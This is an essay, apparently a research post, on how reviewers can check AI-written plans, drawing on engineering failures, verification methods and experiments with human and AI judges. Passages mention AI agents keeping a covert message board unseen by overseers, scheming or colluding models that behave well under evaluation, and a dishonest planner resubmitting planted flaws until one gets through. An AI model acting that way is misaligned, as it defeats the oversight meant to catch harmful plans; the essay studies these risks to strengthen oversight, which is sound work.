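These cases cannot show how often test points work, because collapses lead to inquiries, while excavations that change course in time seldom make the news. But comparing the cases suggests which conditions matter, and more accurate instruments alone would probably not have saved either excavation.

The limit has to be set independently of the reading it will be compared with. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds depend on the number of looks and the accepted error rate, so the patients' results cannot change them. At Nicoll Highway, however, the engineers could use the breach itself to argue for a different expectation. A plan can allow revisions, since the first limit may be too strict, but the person who proposes a revision should not be the one who approves it. The proposer should also have to show that the structure is still safe under the new assumptions,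 with work suspended until then.

Somebody also has to be able to act on the reading without too much harm to their own interests. Members of a monitoring committee lose nothing when a trial stops, but Geoconsult would have had to tell its own customer to stop digging. Paying the monitoring firm directly, as the LTA now does, removes part of this pressure, although a client with an opening date to meet may not want to stop either. Writing down the response beforehand helps because a manager then has to justify continuing the work instead of justifying a halt.

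The quantity being monitored has to respond early to the failure that matters. Deaths are a direct measure of a heart drug's effect, but they accumulate slowly, so a trial needs thousands of patients. Wall movement appears early but shows little about a weak steel joint. Where no single quantity is both direct and early, a planner can use an early proxy to decide when to investigate, and wait for more direct evidence before taking drastic action.

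The last condition, from Peck, is that the plan can still be changed when the reading arrives. A trial can stop giving a drug the same day, but an excavation in soft clay can keep moving after the digging stops, so the prepared response may have to be adding struts or putting soil and water back into the trench. These measures take days and need materials already on site. A plan that lists only "stop work" beside a trip level is therefore incomplete.

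## What to require of an AI-generated plan

An engineer who asks for a second version of an excavation plan may wait weeks for it, but an AI system can rewrite a long plan in minutes. A reviewer can therefore require things of an AI that would be too much work for a person, such as a separate test point for every step. Here the *planner* is the AI system that writes the plan, and the *reviewer* is the person or separate system that decides whether to accept it.

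### Planners that propose, people who choose

In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed the *open agency model*, which splits this work into roles. Some AI systems propose several different plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry out its parts within fixed budgets and schedules. Much earlier writing on AI safety instead imagined a single system that both makes plans and carries them out, so that people might have only one chance to give it the right goals. In Drexler's model, whoever carries out a plan has to be able to follow it, and he regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

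His follow-up, *Role Architectures*, explains why this might work even with unreliable AI. If people carry out a plan in small steps and can revise it after each one, no single proposal or evaluation has to be right. Separating the roles also takes little extra effort, because one general model can often fill several of them with different instructions. Drexler thinks the arrangement suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug better than tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car.

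Choosing among finished plans gives people less control than it seems. Picking one plan out of 16 gives the planner as much information about what people want as four yes-or-no answers, and picking one out of four billion gives only as much as 32. A plan of a few pages contains thousands of small decisions, and the planner makes nearly all of them. Reviewers who return drafts with comments have much more influence.

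Using one model for several roles also has a drawback. Yoav Hollander, who helped invent a standard method of checking chip designs, works at Foretellix, which sells verification tools for self-driving vehicles. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026), he warns that a checker with the same origins as the system it checks may fail in the same ways, or settle on the same loopholes without the two communicating. He recommends using models from different families and rewording the material before the checker reads it.

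### Keeping a record of what nobody checked

Hollander's method is *coverage-driven verification*. The verifier lists the ways situations can vary, which for a self-driving car might be the manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the weather. A program then generates random situations, checks how the system behaves in each, and counts how many fall into each combination. Coverage here means the share of these combinations that the tests have reached, which is different from fault coverage.

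Suppose six things can vary and each has five possible values. There are 5^6, or 15,625, full combinations, but only 15 × 25 = 375 pairs of values. Each random situation contains 15 pairs, so 1,000 random situations include each pair 40 times on average. They have only about a 6% chance of including a particular full combination, so they will probably miss a failure that needs six specific values at once.

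Untested combinations stay on the record as a remaining risk. Hollander also wants verifiers to look for missing checks. His example is a covert message board that OpenAI's AI agents kept inside one of the company's internal systems in 2026. It went unnoticed for months because nobody had built a check that would have found it.

His more ambitious proposal, in Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025), is to ask a very capable AI to build and verify a machine that does X, rather than to do X itself. The machine is limited to its task and can't radically improve itself, so every new version must be verified again. The AI tests the machine in many simulated situations and writes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the machine is safe enough to use. People can audit the safety case and veto the machine.

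The method needs an AI that follows the process and accepts the veto, and Hollander (2025) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. He has no solution for *scheming*, in which an AI hides its aims and adapts its behaviour to the checks, and he says that collusion among several AI systems could make the proposal fail. He still calls the method practical, arguing that broad testing exposes most of the simpler tricks and that logged simulations make spot checks easy, so a scheming AI always risks exposure.

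That risk exists only if the misbehaviour would appear in a spot check. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), Hollander accepts that random tests don't catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of evaluation. A written plan is easier to check in this respect because its text stays the same whether or not anyone is examining it, but the systems that carry it out may behave differently when observed. Hollander draws his approach by analogy from chips and vehicles, and he reports no experiment showing how well it works on AI systems.

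### Is a plan easier to check than to write?

Drexler and Hollander both rely on checking a plan being easier than writing one. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this is often false. The belief comes partly from computer science, where many problems in the class NP seem much harder to solve than to check. But Wentworth points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. His example of a task that is harder to check than to do is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

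Wentworth argues that an adversary makes checking even harder. To confirm that software is secure, a reviewer has to rule out every input that could break it, while an attacker needs to find only one. He thinks reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a reviewer can reject work that is hard to judge and ask for something clearer. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one too close to six inches to measure easily, can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a reviewer can return any program that doesn't obviously stop. Christiano added that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so reviewers can use AI critics to look for flaws. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code with a hidden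 malicious function, and thought that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after an explanation.

Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice a real flaw that is hard to confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. Christiano replied that the question can be settled in software, where someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack.

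Wentworth's example holds for programs in general, but a reviewer can choose to accept only certain kinds. A program always stops if every loop fixes its number of repetitions before it starts and no part of the program can call itself. The reviewer can check both conditions by looking at the loops and calls.

Any mechanical rule like this, which accepts only programs that always stop, also rejects some useful-looking programs that always stop. Suppose a computer can list the accepted programs as P1, P2, P3 and so on, where each turns one whole number into another. A program D can then take a number n, run the nth program on n, and add 1. D always stops, but it gives a different answer from P1 on the number 1, from P2 on the number 2, and so on, so no program on the list does what D does. For programs this matters little in practice, because fixed-length loops cover nearly everything people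 want to compute.

The loss can be larger for plans. An excavation wall designed for the worst soil, for example, is easy to check but wasteful. Suppose that the best plan is worth 100, the best easily checked plan is worth 90, and a flawed plan is worth −1,000. If a share p of the hard-to-check plans is flawed, accepting one is worth 100 − 1,100p on average. Insisting on the easily checked plan is then better on average if more than about 1 in 110 of the hard-to-check plans is flawed. This assumes that a working, easily checked plan exists and that the check never fails. Training the planner to write checkable plans may also make it perform worse, a loss known as the legibility tax.

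Christiano's remedy works only if the reviewer notices that a plan is hard to check, so it misses plans that merely look simple. Returning plans also gives a dishonest planner more attempts to get a flaw past the reviewer. If the reviewer spots a planted flaw 90% of the time and the planner replaces each one with a new flaw, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A reviewer should therefore limit resubmissions and treat a flaw that looks deliberate as a reason to stop using the planner.

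AI critics have a similar limit. They can make a particular flaw easy to confirm, but if they find nothing, the reviewer can trust that result only as far as the critics' past record justifies.

People still disagree about whether a capable planner can write a plan that seems clear to the reviewer but contains a serious flaw that no critic can demonstrate. I doubt that argument alone can settle this for plans that act on the world. Nobody can safely test a new treatment on an entire city's water supply the way a programmer can test an attack on a copy of some software. Reviewers can check some of the plan's claims completely before work starts, but others only as people carry it out.

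### Answers that come with a certificate

A claim that calculation can settle should come with a *certificate*, extra output that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose a plan has to split 1,000 maintenance jobs between Monday and Tuesday, and 5,000 pairs of jobs would interfere with each other if done on the same day. A simple algorithm puts one job on Monday, all the jobs that interfere with it on Tuesday, all the jobs that interfere with those on Monday, and so on. If this leaves any jobs unassigned, it starts again with one of them.

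If the algorithm succeeds, it returns the schedule, which mathematicians call a *two-colouring*. The reviewer checks the 5,000 pairs to confirm that no two interfering jobs share a day.

If the algorithm puts two interfering jobs on the same day, it follows the chains of conflicts back from both until they meet, and returns an *odd cycle*, a ring with an odd number of jobs in which each job interferes with the next. For example, A might interfere with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A is on Monday, B has to be on Tuesday, C on Monday, D on Tuesday and E on Monday, which puts E on the same day as A. Putting A on Tuesday just swaps the days. The reviewer has to confirm only these five conflicts to know that no valid schedule exists, instead of trusting the planner or trying 2^1000 schedules.

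The reviewer doesn't need to understand the algorithm or trust whoever wrote it. This answers Wentworth's worry about adversaries for claims of this kind, as long as the list of conflicts is correct, since a planner could get a bad schedule accepted by leaving a conflict off the list.

Mathematical proofs can be certificates too. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results that had been open for at least a decade. Lean programmers mark an unproven step with the word "sorry", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the count of "sorry" given in the repository was zero.

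The release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, but only some of its results came with a certificate. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company shared Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%.

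OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

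### What a proof leaves unchecked

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid without confirming that it proves what people think it does. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a computer-checked proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The Lean check is therefore not evidence that the paper's argument is right.

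The gap is wider when a proof concerns something physical. John Rushby of SRI, a research institute in California, explains that formal verification shows one formal model is consistent with another, usually a model of the implementation with a model of the specification. Other evidence has to show that the implementation model matches the real system, that the specification model captures what people wanted, and that the version in use is the one engineers verified.

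Even a perfect match with the specification can leave people in danger, because the specification may omit something. Hollander calls such an omission a *spec bug* and gives the real example of a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had written a rule for this because nobody had considered that a robot could be dangerous while standing still.

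A proof can be correct and still give a reviewer little help in deciding whether to want the result. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

A planner could supply a proof that, in a computer model of a city's pipes, the water always contains enough disinfectant. The proof would not show that the model includes everything the disinfectant can do to the pipes, so the plan also needs measurements to check for effects the model leaves out.

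### Telling failure from success in time

A measurement is useful only if its result would differ if the plan were failing. Kalman's rank test determines whether two different starting states can produce identical readings. In *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995), Meera Sampath and four colleagues ask a similar question about two histories.

They treat a system as a sequence of events, some of which leave a record. A failure is an event that leaves none. Let s be any sequence that ends in a failure of type F, let t be any continuation of it, and let P(st) be the record that the whole sequence leaves. The system is *diagnosable* if, for each type of failure, there is a number n that makes this true:

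if t contains at least n events, every possible sequence whose record is P(st) contains a failure of type F

So at most n events after a failure, nobody who reads the record can mistake it for a record of success.

Suppose that a city with old lead pipes changes the disinfectant in its water, and that the change may dissolve the coating that keeps lead out of the water. Let S be the switch, g a routine test that finds enough disinfectant and no germs, and f the loss of the coating, which leaves no record:

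| Measurements | Record if the coating survives | Record if the coating dissolves |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tests only | S g g g g g g g g … | S g g g g g g g g … |
| A lead reading after every four routine tests | S g g g g low g g g g low … | S g g g g high g g g g high … |

If the city runs only routine tests, the two records never differ, so the plan is not diagnosable. Adding lead readings reveals the loss of the coating within five events.

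A computer can check a large plan by running two copies of it side by side, one with the failure and one without, and allowing only moves that keep their records identical. If the pair can continue like this forever, the plan is not diagnosable. A plan with 200 states has at most 40,000 pairs of states, which a computer can examine quickly.

The formal test needs some adjustment before a reviewer can use it. It accepts any bound on the delay before detection, so a plan that revealed a failure after ten years would pass. The reviewer has to set the bound, and it should be a length of time, not a count of events. The test also rejects any plan whose checks could, by chance, keep missing a problem indefinitely. If a lead reading misses a real problem one time in five, the plan fails, although the chance of three misses in a row is under 1%. A requirement such as "a 99% chance of detection within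 six weeks" is more useful. The test also covers only the failures that someone has put in the model, so a diagnosable plan can still fail in a way that nobody listed.

### Six entries for every step

A plan that meets these conditions should give the reviewer the following for each step:

- **Assumption:** something that has to be true for the step to work, in words that a measurement could contradict.
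- **Observable:** what someone will measure, with the values the planner expects if the assumption is true and if it is false.
- **Trip level:** the value that starts the response. The planner and reviewer agree on it before the step begins.
- **Delay:** the longest time from the failure to a reading that reveals it, including time in a laboratory.
- **Response:** an action that people have prepared and have the authority to take, and how long it needs.
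- **Who measures:** a person or organisation that loses nothing if the reading is bad and reports directly to the reviewer.

A reviewer without subject expertise can reject many plans on these entries alone. For example, an entry may be missing, the expected values for success and failure may overlap, or the delay and the response together may take longer than the harm takes to occur.

The plan as a whole also needs certificates for the claims that calculation can settle and a list of the failures it accounts for. Critics from a different family of models and people who know the site should add to that list. Following Hollander, the planner should state which combinations of conditions nobody has tested.

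### Washington's water

In November 2000, the Washington Aqueduct, run by the US Army Corps of Engineers, switched the disinfectant in Washington, DC's water from free chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, to reduce the harmful by-products that chlorine forms. But the free chlorine had also helped to keep a hard, insoluble layer of lead oxide on the inside of the city's lead pipes, and with chloramine the layer began to dissolve.

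Federal law already required the local utility, the Water and Sewer Authority, to measure lead at the taps of high-risk homes. If more than 10% of samples exceeded 15 parts per billion, the utility had to act. In the year to June 2002, 10% of samples exceeded 75 parts per billion. In 2003, about two-thirds of the 6,118 homes tested were over 15. Most residents learned of the problem in January 2004, when the Washington Post reported it.

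Lead levels fell when the Aqueduct went back to free chlorine for a few weeks in spring 2004, which pointed to chloramine as the cause. In August 2004 the Aqueduct began adding phosphate throughout the city to form a new protective layer, and in 2005 levels were down to about the limit. A 2009 study by Marc Edwards and colleagues found that high blood lead was more than four times as common among the city's youngest children in 2001–2003 as in 2000.

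An AI planner asked to make the same change in a similar city could fill in the entries like this. The numbers are illustrative, and the lead levels are those that 10% of samples exceed, in parts per billion (ppb):

| Step | Assumption | Observable | Trip level | Delay | Response | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the new water through old lead pipes in a laboratory for a year | The layer inside the pipes survives | Lead in the water, compared with similar pipes on the old water, weekly | 50% more lead, four weeks running | 5 weeks | Add phosphate and repeat the test before going on | A university |
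| Switch one district | Homes behave like the laboratory pipes | Lead in 100 homes there and 100 elsewhere, every two weeks | 9 ppb | 3 weeks | Deliver filters within a week and return to free chlorine | The health department |
| Switch the whole city | The district is typical | Lead in 300 homes across the city, every two weeks | 9 ppb | 3 weeks | Deliver filters within a week and add phosphate | The health department |
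| Stay on chloramine | By-products fall | By-products in the water, monthly | Less than a 20% fall after six months | 7 months | Reconsider the choice of disinfectant | The regulator |
| Stay on chloramine | Bacteria do not feed on the ammonia | Chloramine at the far ends of the network, weekly | Below 1 milligram per litre, two weeks running | 3 weeks | Flush the pipes and use free chlorine for a month | The utility, with spot checks by the regulator |

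The trip level of 9 ppb follows from the delays. If lead might rise by 1.5 ppb a week, it could rise by 6 ppb over the two weeks between readings, the week in the laboratory and the week needed to deliver filters, and 15 − 6 is 9. A city that already had 12 ppb before the switch would be above the trip level, so it would need to hand out filters first. The plan includes homes outside the district because lead in tap water often rises in summer, and without them nobody could tell whether the season or the chloramine had caused a rise.

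Washington had an observable, a trip level and a legal response, but nobody had tied them to the change of disinfectant. The response was also badly matched to the cause. The law required the utility to replace 7% of its lead pipes a year, a rate at which replacing them all would have taken 14 years, and allowed it to count a pipe as replaced if a sample from the home was below the limit. About 19 months passed between the switch and the end of the sampling period that revealed the problem, and 26 more before phosphate treatment covered the city. A prepared response would have saved more time than faster readings would have.

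The table was written with hindsight. Few water engineers in 2000 expected chloramine to dissolve the layer, so a planner or reviewer might not have listed that assumption. They could still have asked for lead readings before and after the switch, because it was well known that the city had lead pipes and that lead harms children. A measurement close to the harm can reveal a failure whose mechanism nobody has thought of. A fairer trial of the six entries would use plans whose flaws the reviewers don't know in advance.

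## How well reviewers and automatic checks catch faulty AI plans

In smaller trials of this kind, people or AI systems judged an AI's plans or finished work without knowing which contained errors. None used the six entries, and the longest plans had only a handful of steps. But the trials do show how reviewers make mistakes, which should influence what a plan includes.

A reviewer can accept a faulty plan, which is the equivalent of a test escape, or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm. Either rate is easy to misread without the other, since someone who rejects everything catches every fault. One figure combines them:

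informedness = share of faulty plans rejected − share of sound plans rejected

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0.

### People who read a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited people online to work with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, and analysed the results of 248 participants. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and comparatively weak model, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant while it worked, some could do both and some neither.

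Three of the six plans had a flaw. The assistant performs one action for each main step, but its plan for two currency exchanges put both into one step, so the second exchange never happened. The plan for paying a credit card bill left out looking up the full card number. The plan for booking a television repair had an unnecessary last step, and in the paper's example, the assistant sent the repair request twice.

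Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted a yes as right if experts rated the plan 5 out of 5, and a no as right if they rated it lower. Depending on the task and the group, 3% to 27% of participants were right about each flawed plan, compared with 75% to 97% for the sound plans.

This looks as if people judge good plans well and bad plans badly. But someone who trusts every plan will also be right about all the good ones and wrong about all the bad ones. The table shows the 63 participants who could change neither the plan nor its execution:

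| Task | Experts' rating of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of reviewers trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one. Their informedness, the difference between these two rates, was about 0.01, so their answers gave almost no information about which plans had flaws.

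The table also shows a weakness in the measure. He and colleagues asked people about the outcome but scored their answers against the rating of the plan. About as many people trusted the credit card plan as got a correct result from it, yet their trust was scored as a mistake. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request, so most people who trusted the plan got a wrong result and were still scored as right. The clearest failure is the currency exchange, where 89% trusted a plan that never worked.

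There are other reasons to be cautious about the figures. The three flawed plans were for the three tasks that a small pilot group had rated as riskier, so the effects of risk and of flaws are hard to separate. Participants earned a bonus of only 5 pence for each good plan or correct result. The currency flaw came from how this assistant turns steps into actions, which participants had learned from a short tutorial, so someone who knew a lot about currency exchange but had forgotten the tutorial would not have spotted it.

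Letting people edit the plans did little good. Their edits raised the currency plan's rating slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.3, and 10% to 13% of those runs then succeeded, up from none. But the edits made the television repair plan and all three sound plans worse on average. The share of correct results for the alarm fell from around 92% to around 79%. Reviewers who change a plan without a specific reason to think it is wrong are quite likely to damage it.

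Correcting the assistant while it worked helped most on the Japan trip task, where the success rate rose from about 5% to just over 20%. The error appeared on the screen when the assistant picked an itinerary, and participants could compare the itinerary with the request. Nearly four in five still ended up with the wrong result, so having the evidence in view was not enough. A test point when the assistant picked the itinerary would have prompted them to compare it with the request.

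### Displays that help people find errors

A better display might help reviewers make such comparisons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the last two, participants judged finished work instead of plans, but the agent's record of its steps, like a long plan, contained far more detail than they wanted to read.

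In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed a log that recorded three items added to the shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the log was only an indirect sign of the actual state.

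The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a *specification*, which listed the task's requirements, with check marks, and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be because some errors were easier to spot. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The orderly sequence of steps reassured them, even though the agent had carried out one step incorrectly.

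The third study tested an improved version of the specification against the ordinary record. Each participant judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display. The counts below follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of response:

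| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy improved only because there were two fewer false alarms. People who caught an error took about 40 seconds less with the new display, but with so few participants this difference could be chance.

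The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so an organisation could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers. This result also comes from a few people and is only just statistically significant.

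The check marks may be part of the explanation. The researchers built the displays by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement. People found the list easy to use and relied on it heavily. One participant said the marks made the system look completely confident.

Participants could also do each task themselves in the browser, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Some participants said they would not do this in everyday use, so the error rate there could be higher with either display.

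### How much an AI judge should read at once

An AI judge can read every step of a long plan, which few people have time to do. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) measured how the judge's accuracy depends on how many planned actions it reads at once. The study took correct sequences of actions from two simulated settings, an online shop's customer service and a set of everyday apps. It made a faulty copy of each sequence by replacing the last action with a wrong one, such as cancelling another customer's order. Six AI models judged the correct and faulty versions separately, reading the last one, two, three, five or eight actions.

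The judges could see the results of all the actions before the stretch under review, because those had already run. They could not see results for actions within the stretch. The table shows two of the judges on the shop tasks:

| Actions read at once | Llama 3.3 70B: faulty rejected | Llama: sound rejected | Llama: informedness | Claude Opus 4.8: faulty rejected | Claude: sound rejected | Claude: informedness |
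|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Llama caught more of the faulty sequences as they got longer, but only because it was rejecting almost everything. All six judges did best with one or two actions in both settings, although some still had an informedness of 0.2 to 0.3 at eight actions with the apps.

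Missing results seem to be the main cause of the rise in false alarms on longer stretches. Han and colleagues had told the judges not to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, but on long stretches the judges increasingly gave missing evidence as their reason for rejecting. When they supplied the real results of the earlier actions, Llama's false alarms on eight shop actions fell from 94% to 29%, and its informedness rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Supplying predicted results instead of real ones made almost no difference at that length. In the app setting, real results removed only about 38% of the rise in false alarms, so something else also contributes.

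Cutting a plan into short pieces would not solve this problem for someone reviewing all of it before the work starts, because there are no results yet. The experiment supports reviewing each step once the results of the previous steps are in. This requires the earlier steps to produce results that the reviewer can see, which is the purpose of test points.

Errors in the middle of a long sequence of actions can also be hard to find. The smallest judge caught an error in the last of eight actions every time, but it also rejected every sound sequence of that length, so this result means little. When it had to locate an error in the fourth action, it succeeded only 24% of the time.

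Combining several reviews did not help much. Han and colleagues tried rejecting a sequence if the judge had rejected it at any of the five lengths. On the shop tasks, this rule rejected every sequence, faulty or sound, for all six judges. Majority voting did better, but still worse than the best single length.

As with built-in tests in aircraft, even the best judge in the table would raise mostly false alarms if errors were rare. If 1 action in 50 were faulty, only about 38% of Claude's rejections would be correct, even when it read one action at a time. That estimate is uncertain because the shop tasks provided only 31 sound sequences, so the 3.2% false-alarm rate reflects a single wrong rejection. The judges that Han and colleagues tested raised fewer false alarms on correct actions drafted by an AI agent, but the number still rose as the sequences got longer.

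Han and colleagues planted a single error in each faulty sequence. They did not test a planner that knew how many actions the judge reads at once, which might spread a harmful change over several stretches of actions.

### Where to spend a few human reviews

A person can't review a long plan after every one or two steps, so someone has to decide which steps to review. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model this choice mathematically. In their model, an AI produces work in a fixed number of steps without knowing exactly what the person wants. Each review takes the person time but brings the work back into line with what they want, and the expected error then grows with the number of steps since the review.

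Luo and Ding show that if later reviews take more effort because there is more to read, the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on, so the best schedule has more reviews near the start.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the work has 12 steps and the person can review it twice. The first step after a review, or after the start, adds 1 unit of error, the second adds 2, and so on. A review after step s costs s units, since the person reads everything so far:

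| Reviews after | Error | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 3 and 7 | 6 + 10 + 15 = 31 | 10 | 41 |
| Steps 4 and 8 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Steps 5 and 9 | 15 + 10 + 6 = 31 | 14 | 45 |

In this example, evenly spaced reviews give the least error, but slightly earlier ones save enough reading time to be better overall. The gain from moving the reviews earlier is only 1 unit in 42, so a planner with a good reason to put a review elsewhere should do so.

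Luo and Ding report that experiments with AI agents writing literature reviews and building web pages agree with the principle. Mistakes in such work are easy to undo. Their model also assumes that the error depends only on how long ago the last review was, at whatever stage of the work. Many physical plans are not like this. The trench beside the Nicoll Highway collapsed when it was about 30 metres deep, out of a planned 33, and switching a whole city's water supply is riskier than any laboratory test that comes before it. For such plans, a review just before an irreversible step is probably worth more than the formula suggests.

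The model also assumes that review improves the work. Some participants in He and colleagues' experiment made sound plans worse, which is a reason to check that assumption before relying on any schedule.

### Accounts of checking that make judges suspicious

AI planners often describe how carefully they have checked their own work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that such descriptions made some AI judges too suspicious, although a reviewer might expect them to make judges too trusting.

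Researchers asked five AI models to judge an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each restaurant had to meet several criteria, such as price and good service, and the recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the judges could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its checking. Some prompts included no account, while others included a four-step summary or a detailed walk through each criterion. The most elaborate version also claimed that the assistant had double-checked the criterion it had broken.

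The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, and in 98% of those cases they named the right criterion. But false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, so informedness (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) fell from about 0.6 to 0.4. Most of the rise came from three open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3-Next, rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The false-alarm rates of two Anthropic models changed much less.

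In about 60% of the false alarms, the judge's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a customer review was about. This fault came from the researchers' deliberate choice of how to present the evidence, and they corrected it in a second version by adding the restaurant's name to each review. With the most elaborate account, Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate then fell from 96% to 65%. The same fix is easy to make in a plan by labelling each piece of evidence with the step and assumption it supports.

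Even with labels, the false alarm rate of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 5% to 30% as the account became more elaborate. Some judges seemed to treat a criterion as broken unless a review confirmed it was met. A detailed account contains more claims, so it may give such a judge more to doubt.

Confidence was again a poor guide to whether a judgment was correct in the worst case. Qwen3-Next's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma 3's confidence was almost 16 points lower when it was wrong, so a person could use it to decide which rejections to review.

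Chen and colleagues calculate that, in their tasks, the extra rejections that come with a detailed account are worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true of a plan for a city's water. But the calculation is based on a gain of only 1.4 percentage points in detection, in tasks where the evidence of the error was easy to see. The experiment does not show whether an elaborate account could distract a judge from an error that is hard to find.

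The AI judges in these experiments rejected too much, while the people accepted too much. This may not be a real difference between people and AI, because Chen and colleagues told their AI judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and did not test people on the same tasks.

### Who writes the checks

The experiments also include several kinds of automatic or ready-made check, and the result depended heavily on where each one came from.

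The check marks in the new display for Magentic-UI came from the agent's own record, so they were wrong whenever the agent was wrong about its own work. The marks in such a display could still help a reviewer find the relevant evidence, but the reviewer should not count a green mark as a passed test.

In Han and colleagues' experiment, the first check was the database that the agent was changing. It refuses some impossible actions. The researchers tried out each planted error on a copy of the database and kept only those it accepted, so this check missed all of them by design. The 200 faulty actions in the shop tasks were of the following kinds:

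| Kind of error | Number | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a record that belongs to another customer | 40 | A rule that compares the record's owner with the customer |
| Performs the requested action with a wrong detail | 100 | A comparison with what the customer asked for |
| Makes an extra change that nobody requested | 60 | A list of everything the customer asked for |

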